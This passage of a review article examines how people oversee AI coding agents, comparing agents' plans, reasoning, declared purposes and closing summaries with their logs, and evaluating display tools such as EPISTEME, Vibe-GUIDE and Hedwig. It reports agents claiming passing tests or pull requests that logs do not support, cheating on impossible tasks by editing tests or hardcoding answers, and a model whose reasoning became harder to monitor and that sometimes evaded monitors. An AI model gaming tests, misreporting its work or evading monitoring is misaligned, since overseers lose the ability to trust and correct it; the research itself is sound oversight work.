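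Developers said that AI made review faster and better, but those who used it for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This correlational result could hide a real benefit, because developers who are struggling have the most reason to try AI review. Even if it helped them, they might end up only as comfortable as colleagues who never needed it. Still, the result does count against the idea that buying a review tool is enough to keep up.

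Reviewers were also changing what they looked for. Among 322 people who had worked before AI-assisted coding, 71% agreed that they now focused more on matters such as design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This check would help in a case like the rewrite run.

Some interviewees chose to leave small defects to AI and concentrate on the design, but others had too much code to read closely. In the survey, 44% said that code authors discussed designs with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Reviewers may therefore first see a major design decision when the code is already finished and harder to change.

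The most popular remedies moved work away from reviewers or gave them more support. For example, an author could get an AI review and fix the problems it found before asking a colleague to look. If the author does this properly, the colleague can spend less time on each change without being less careful. The ratings reflect developers' impressions, and Newman and colleagues didn't measure whether teams that used these remedies had shorter queues or fewer defects.

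### The missing data on defects

There is fairly good evidence that AI tools cause developers to submit more code. The evidence that this extra code reduced human review is weaker, because the studies of review tracked companies and projects over time without a comparison group. At He and colleagues' company, the extra code very plausibly did reduce human review, since reviewers' load doubled. But the company also introduced automated review in the same period, so some of the decline may reflect a deliberate decision to trust it.

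Hardly anything is known about the consequences. To find out, a company would need to trace each defect or incident to the change that introduced it, and know whether a person had commented on the change, approved it silently or never opened it. It would also need to record how serious each problem was and how long it went unnoticed. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal by Chan and others that AI companies analyse their defects in much this way.

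Comparing reviewed with unreviewed changes could mislead. Teams tend to send risky changes to people and let routine ones through, so the reviewed changes might cause more incidents even if review works well. A company could avoid this by randomly choosing which changes get human review. If 1% of changes without human review led to an incident and review halved that rate, about 4,700 changes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged around 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could collect this sample in less than two months, though problems that are slow to appear would take longer to count.

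Few companies would randomly skip review of changes to a payment system, and a trial limited to harmless changes would provide little evidence about dangerous ones. A company that already approves some changes automatically could more safely pick a few hundred of those at random, have experienced developers examine them thoroughly, and count the serious defects. If the developers found none in 300, the true rate would probably be below 1%, not counting defects that careful readers also miss.

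## Whether an agent's account shows what it did

Reviewers who can't read every change need something shorter to read. Without being prompted, coding agents describe what they plan to do and what they have done. A tool can also show only selected parts of a run. Supporters of the four views disagree about how far a reviewer can rely on these descriptions or excerpts.

### Four accounts of one run

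An agent can describe its work at four points. It may write a plan before it starts. Between tool calls, many models produce visible reasoning (also called chain of thought), which is text in which the model works out its next step. Some harnesses also require the model to give a reason, called a declared purpose, before they execute a tool call. The agent can also write a summary when it finishes.

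In the rewrite run from the login-timeout example, all four could mislead a reader without containing a plain falsehood.

| Account | What the agent might write | What the reader would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | "Find where the login expires, correct it, run the tests." | The correction will be a new session module, and a test will fail |
| Visible reasoning | "An open page should count as activity, so this test is out of date." | Nobody asked for open pages to count |
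| Declared purpose | "Update the test to match the new session behaviour." | The test protected people who walk away from a shared computer |
| Closing summary | "Fixed the login timeout. All tests pass." | The new module and the altered test |

The declared purpose is the most useful of these because it at least shows that a test changed. A reader would still have to judge whether the new behaviour was right.

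### Closing summaries and the log

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' plans and closing summaries with the logged tool calls in the SWE-chat data. The typical session had 59 tool calls, and the typical summary contained four claims. On average, a summary's claims referred to 9.4% of its session's calls.

That figure mostly reflects summary length. The method matches each claim to at most one call, so four claims can cover at most four of the 59 calls, or 7%. A sentence like "I updated all twelve files" counts as covering only one edit. Few readers want a summary that lists every file the agent opened.

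The researchers checked 99 of the agents' claims against the logs by hand and found support for only 36. Most of the 99 were claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, so the supported share of all claims is probably higher. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the log showed only searches through the test files. In another, the agent reported creating a pull request that no command had created. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true, for example if the tests had passed in an earlier session.

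A language model checked the same 99 claims and found support for 66. A team that uses a model to compare summaries with logs may therefore overestimate how well the logs support the summaries.

In sessions with a recognisable plan, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Sessions that departed further from the plan were no more likely to need later developer corrections, which fits the earlier evidence that a departure can be sensible.

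Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of the log. The correlation is 0.55, but part of it results from how the resemblance is scored, though some of it may be real. The score is the share of the summary's steps that fit the plan minus the share that fit the log. If the agent carried out the whole plan in order, every step that fits the plan also fits the log, so the score can't favour the plan. It can favour the plan only when the plan and log differ. If some of the correlation is real, summaries would tend to hide departures when readers most need to know about them.

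Like Yin and colleagues, they suggest linking claims to evidence. The display would link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it and mark any outcome without one.

### How EPISTEME works

A declared purpose is easier to check than a summary because it concerns a single action. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, present a harness that refuses to run a shell command until the model declares what kind of action it is and why it is needed. It works as follows:

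1. The model requests a command and fills in two extra fields, a kind and a reason.
2. The harness rejects the request if the kind isn't on its list or the reason is shorter than 20 characters. The model then has to submit it again.
3. The harness runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and compares the project's files before and after.
4. It checks the declared kind against the changes. If a command declared as read-only changed a file, the harness records a contradiction.
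5. It writes the declaration, the output, the changes and any problems to a journal that the agent can't edit.

Three of the seven kinds of action are read-only: collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work. The other four are preparing the environment, making a lasting change, undoing an earlier change and removing temporary files.

For example, an agent might run a command that disables one line of a test file and declare it a read-only experiment. Someone reading only the command couldn't tell whether the agent was experimenting or trying to silence the test. The harness detects that a test file changed and records that the read-only declaration was false. In a stricter mode, it also blocks a command declared read-only if its text contains an editing operation.

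With the file-editing tools, by contrast, the model gives a reason but the harness assigns the kind, so the model can't misstate the kind. If the agent in the rewrite run used these tools for both of its edits, neither would cause a contradiction. The harness would flag the edited test only if the team had listed it as a protected file.

### The test on tasks that require cheating

Bobadilla and colleagues tested EPISTEME on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task descriptions. Code that follows the description can't pass every test, so the agent should report the faulty test. An agent that gets every test to pass has cheated, either by changing the tests or by fitting its code to the wrong answer.

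Two open-weight models attempted 206 tasks each. The harness recorded problems but didn't intervene.

| Model | Completed runs | Runs with cheating | Stated reason revealed the cheating | Effects contradicted the declared kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 197 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 203 | 31 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 400 | 49 | 44 | 3 |

The journal exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs (90%; 95% confidence interval 78% to 96%). In one of them, the agent's stated reason described "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values" for passing the tests.

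The agents' stated reasons revealed all 44 runs. The three contradictions occurred in runs already identified this way, so the comparison with actual effects, the most distinctive part of the design, found no additional runs. The comparison covered little of the agents' work, because they made 94% of their changes with the file-editing tools. Bobadilla and colleagues note that requiring agents to declare a kind for those edits would extend the check. This might not help much, since an edit declared as a lasting change fits that description whether or not the agent is cheating.

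In three of the five runs that escaped, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, for example that the test expected the wrong value. A rule that flags every test edit would catch these three. In the other two, the agent's reason was too general to reveal anything.

The experiment had no comparison group without declarations, so it can't show how much EPISTEME reveals beyond a normal log and diff, or whether having to give a reason makes an agent cheat less. Agents often explain their next step in ordinary text anyway, and a reviewer who read the code might well notice a table of test answers.

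The researchers also didn't measure a false-alarm rate. Two people judged the reasons only in the 49 runs already identified as cheating, after the researchers had located the relevant tool calls. In ordinary use, a reviewer wouldn't know which runs or calls to look at. If the reasons in 10% of the other 351 runs also sounded like cheating, the reviewer would get about 35 false alarms alongside the 44 real cases.

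### Declarations after training

The two models presumably had no training with EPISTEME. If developers trained a model with it, they might reward finished tasks and penalise any cheating that its reasons reveal. The model could then score better by cheating less or by revealing less, and the training wouldn't distinguish between the two.

The declared kind would probably be more reliable than the reason. A harness can compare it with the changed files, so developers could reward accuracy directly. They have no similar check for a reason in free text. If another model scored the reasons, training would favour reasons that model scored highly, which might not be the true ones.

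Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the reasons out of the reward. To measure the effect, they could train two copies of a model, let the reasons affect the reward for only one, and compare how often each reveals cheating on new impossible tasks. Bobadilla and colleagues didn't test any of this, so the 90% figure applies only to models that couldn't earn more reward by giving vague reasons.

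### Whether visible reasoning can be trusted

Visible reasoning, which researchers have studied for longer, raises the same problem. Bobadilla and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning detected cheating far better than one that saw only the agent's actions. But they also cite Turpin and others, who found in 2023 that such reasoning can misrepresent why a model gave an answer.

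These findings are compatible. A reviewer has good grounds to look closer when the reasoning indicates that the agent is about to cheat, but learns much less when the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

Developers also may not see an agent's full reasoning. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 11.5% of sessions contained any reasoning, and the typical passage was 40 characters long, which suggests that the harness stored summaries.

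Evidence from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is less favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and had more control over what that reasoning contained. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

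OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests that push the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text. However, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the LessWrong forum, quotes the model's system card (its published safety report) as saying that monitorability also decreased in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions where nobody encourages the model to hide anything. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card describes the overall decrease as "substantial".

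Lower monitorability also makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra may have behaved better, but if flagging relied partly on reading its reasoning, some of the drop could have occurred because that reasoning revealed less.

OpenAI had long promoted this kind of monitoring. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described visible reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts worried mainly about the precedent set by Astra's design, which repeats part of the model's internal calculation without writing anything down. They feared that other companies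 would take it further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

A team that monitors its agents through their reasoning therefore has to retest the monitor whenever the model changes, because an upgrade that improves the agent's work can also make the monitor less effective.

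### Passi's argument against showing everything

Showing reviewers everything an agent did would spare them from relying on what it writes, but Samir Passi, a researcher on human oversight, argues that this is infeasible and that useful visibility depends on the user, the task and the context. Passi's *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* argues more broadly that effective oversight of agents isn't currently possible, partly because their work is so hard to observe.

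In an example from *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), researchers asked a system of five agents which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words.

There is a lot to read, and the relevant information is scattered across plans, tool calls and stored context. Even then, it may not explain why an agent relaxed a constraint or changed its approach. Someone watching live also has to understand it before the agent moves on. Passi and Singh therefore call for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that the display should emphasise signs of failure while the user can still act on them. An expert on a high-stakes task may need detailed records, while a novice may need alerts and a simple summary.

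The argument is convincing for routine work, but it doesn't rule out full review in every case. Most people could read 7,230 words in about half an hour, which is too long to spend checking the answer to a trivia question but reasonable for a change to a payment system.

One of Passi and Singh's own cases also shows the value of detail. An agent in a biology laboratory had to measure the average speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and off, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The scientists found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had got the result.

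Passi and Singh's argument is about what people should see first, and they still want the details to be available. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and they want organisations to secure access to the logs needed after an incident.

### Vibe-GUIDE: showing where the code changed

*Vibe-GUIDE* shows how an agent's work affects a project's structure, using a graph beside the chat. Each box is a part of the project, named for what it does, and arrows show how the parts work together. Boxes blink while the agent reads or edits the related files, and changed boxes stay highlighted until the developer's next action. A language model draws the graph from the code and updates it after each change. The graph is meant to have at most eight boxes, and the developer can open a box to see more detail.

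In the login-timeout example, the graph would probably highlight a box for settings after one run and a box for user sessions after the other. The developer could see at once that the two runs did different things. The graph might not show the edited test, though, because the boxes represent functions of the software. The graph also doesn't show why the agent made a change.

In the evaluation, 16 developers used the same coding agent, with eight randomly assigned to have the graph and eight to work without it. They had 15 minutes for each of three tasks on a text-formatting program, and each task built on the one before. Afterwards they answered questions about the code.

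| Median result | With the graph | Chat only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the features they built (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Relationships between parts (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact code locations (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Minutes for task 1 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Minutes for task 2 | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Minutes for task 3 | 9.6 | 11.9 |

Overall understanding, the main measure, was about the same in both groups. The graph group seemed to know more about how the parts fit together and less about where the code was, but with so few participants these differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that the chat-only group slowed down after the first task while the graph group kept its pace. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so another study needs to confirm the result.

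The study provides little evidence about how well users catch mistakes, because every participant's code passed all the tests on every task and the tasks contained no planted errors. All eight graph users admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them. The graph listed affected parts after 19 updates, and participants looked into one of those parts before their next request in only nine of those cases. Graph users also reported slightly less trust in the agent than the chat-only group, which is useful only if it leads them to check more.

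### Hedwig: choosing when to ask

*Hedwig* adjusts how often a coding agent stops to ask, based on how the developer has responded before. The developer can set firm limits, such as a ban on edits to a certain folder, and an ordinary program enforces them. For other actions, a small statistical model estimates how acceptable each one is to this developer, using 13 features that include the size and type of the change and how often the developer has refused similar ones.

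An action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but Hedwig marks it for later inspection. If an action scores below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks the developer. Each decision by the developer updates the model.

The evaluation used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of human participants. The researchers trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions from each and compared it with Claude Code, which received the same preferences as written instructions. Both systems did two small tasks that involved 11 edits in total. A separate language model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked to approve four of the edits and the permissive developer none.

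| Invented developer | System | Times it asked | Necessary questions asked | Unnecessary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

Hedwig caught more of the important edits but asked more unnecessary questions. Each combination ran only once, so another run might have reversed the result. The count also leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. The researchers describe the evaluation as illustrative.

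The login-timeout example shows a weakness in learning from approvals. The invented cautious developer refused every configuration change and approved every test change. Trained on those decisions, Hedwig would probably ask about raising the limit to 60 minutes but might let the edited test through without asking. It might still ask about the session module, since it treats security-related files as riskier.

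Approval fatigue could make this worse, because a tired developer who approves everything would lead Hedwig to request approval less often. Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could help it give less weight to reflexive approvals, but the evaluation didn't test this with real people.

### Hidden events and buried events

A person overseeing an agent can miss an important event because a selective display leaves it out or because a complete record lists it among hundreds of others. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found both problems in three 12-participant studies of an agent that uses a web browser.

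In the first study, people used a display that listed every step along with summaries. They found it long and repetitive. Of the 31 completed attempts at the tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result. One person believed an entry that said the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, when it had added only two.

The second study tried three shorter displays. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a display organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

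The researchers then built a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate gain in accuracy, but the added confidence is a concern because confident reviewers are less likely to open the full record.

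Complete information doesn't guarantee detection either. Bobadilla and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ye and others in which 94% of developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent.

Leaving an event out of the display doesn't harm a later investigation if the harness keeps the full record, because an investigator who knows what to look for can search it. But a reviewer who has to make a decision now will miss the event, just as if they had scrolled past it.

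A tool can use a fixed rule to choose what to show reviewers, such as always showing edits to tests. This is predictable, and reviewers can learn what the rule leaves out. If a model chooses instead, it can catch problems that no rule covers, but its choices may vary between runs, and it may miss the same things as the agent. The agent's own closing summary is riskier still, because the agent decides what to include.

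Even a well-chosen signal reveals only some errors. At the biology laboratory, a scientist checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right legs, which should alternate. The plot quickly shows when data come from the wrong legs. But some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others 1, and the plot would still look plausible if an agent mixed these up and attached every label to the wrong frame.

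Random sampling, as in comprehension audits, would help because someone who reads a few randomly chosen runs in full can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to highlight.

### An experiment to compare the designs

None of these studies shows which design helps developers catch the most harmful actions by coding agents. A randomised experiment could, with replay so that everyone oversees the same recorded runs. Developers would decide whether to accept each run, under the same time limit, with one of four displays:

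- the closing summary and the diff
- the complete log
- a selective display
- a selective display that links to the complete log

Some runs would contain a planted problem. Half of the problems should be kinds that the selective display highlights, such as an edited test, and half should be kinds its designers hadn't considered. If all of them were kinds it highlights, the experiment would mainly confirm that people notice what a tool points out. The researchers would count the harmful runs that people accepted and the harmless ones they rejected, and record how long people took and how confident they were.

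Suppose people catch 40% of the problems with one display and 60% with another. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 95 decisions on harmful runs for each display. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take almost 400 for each. Most runs in the experiment should be harmless, because people who keep finding problems become suspicious. If one run in ten is harmful and each developer judges 20 runs, the experiment needs about 48 developers per display even for the larger difference. Somewhat more would be safer, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

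Researchers could use the same experiment to test EPISTEME, showing some developers the log with declared purposes and others the same log without them. They would also have to run the same models on the same tasks with and without declarations to see whether declaring a purpose changes what agents do.

Replaying recorded sessions can't test Hedwig properly, because the developer's decisions are supposed to change what the agent asks about next. Testing it properly would take a trial of several weeks on live work in a protected copy of a project. The researchers could plant a harmful edit after a long series of routine approvals, then check whether Hedwig still asked about it and whether the developer refused it.
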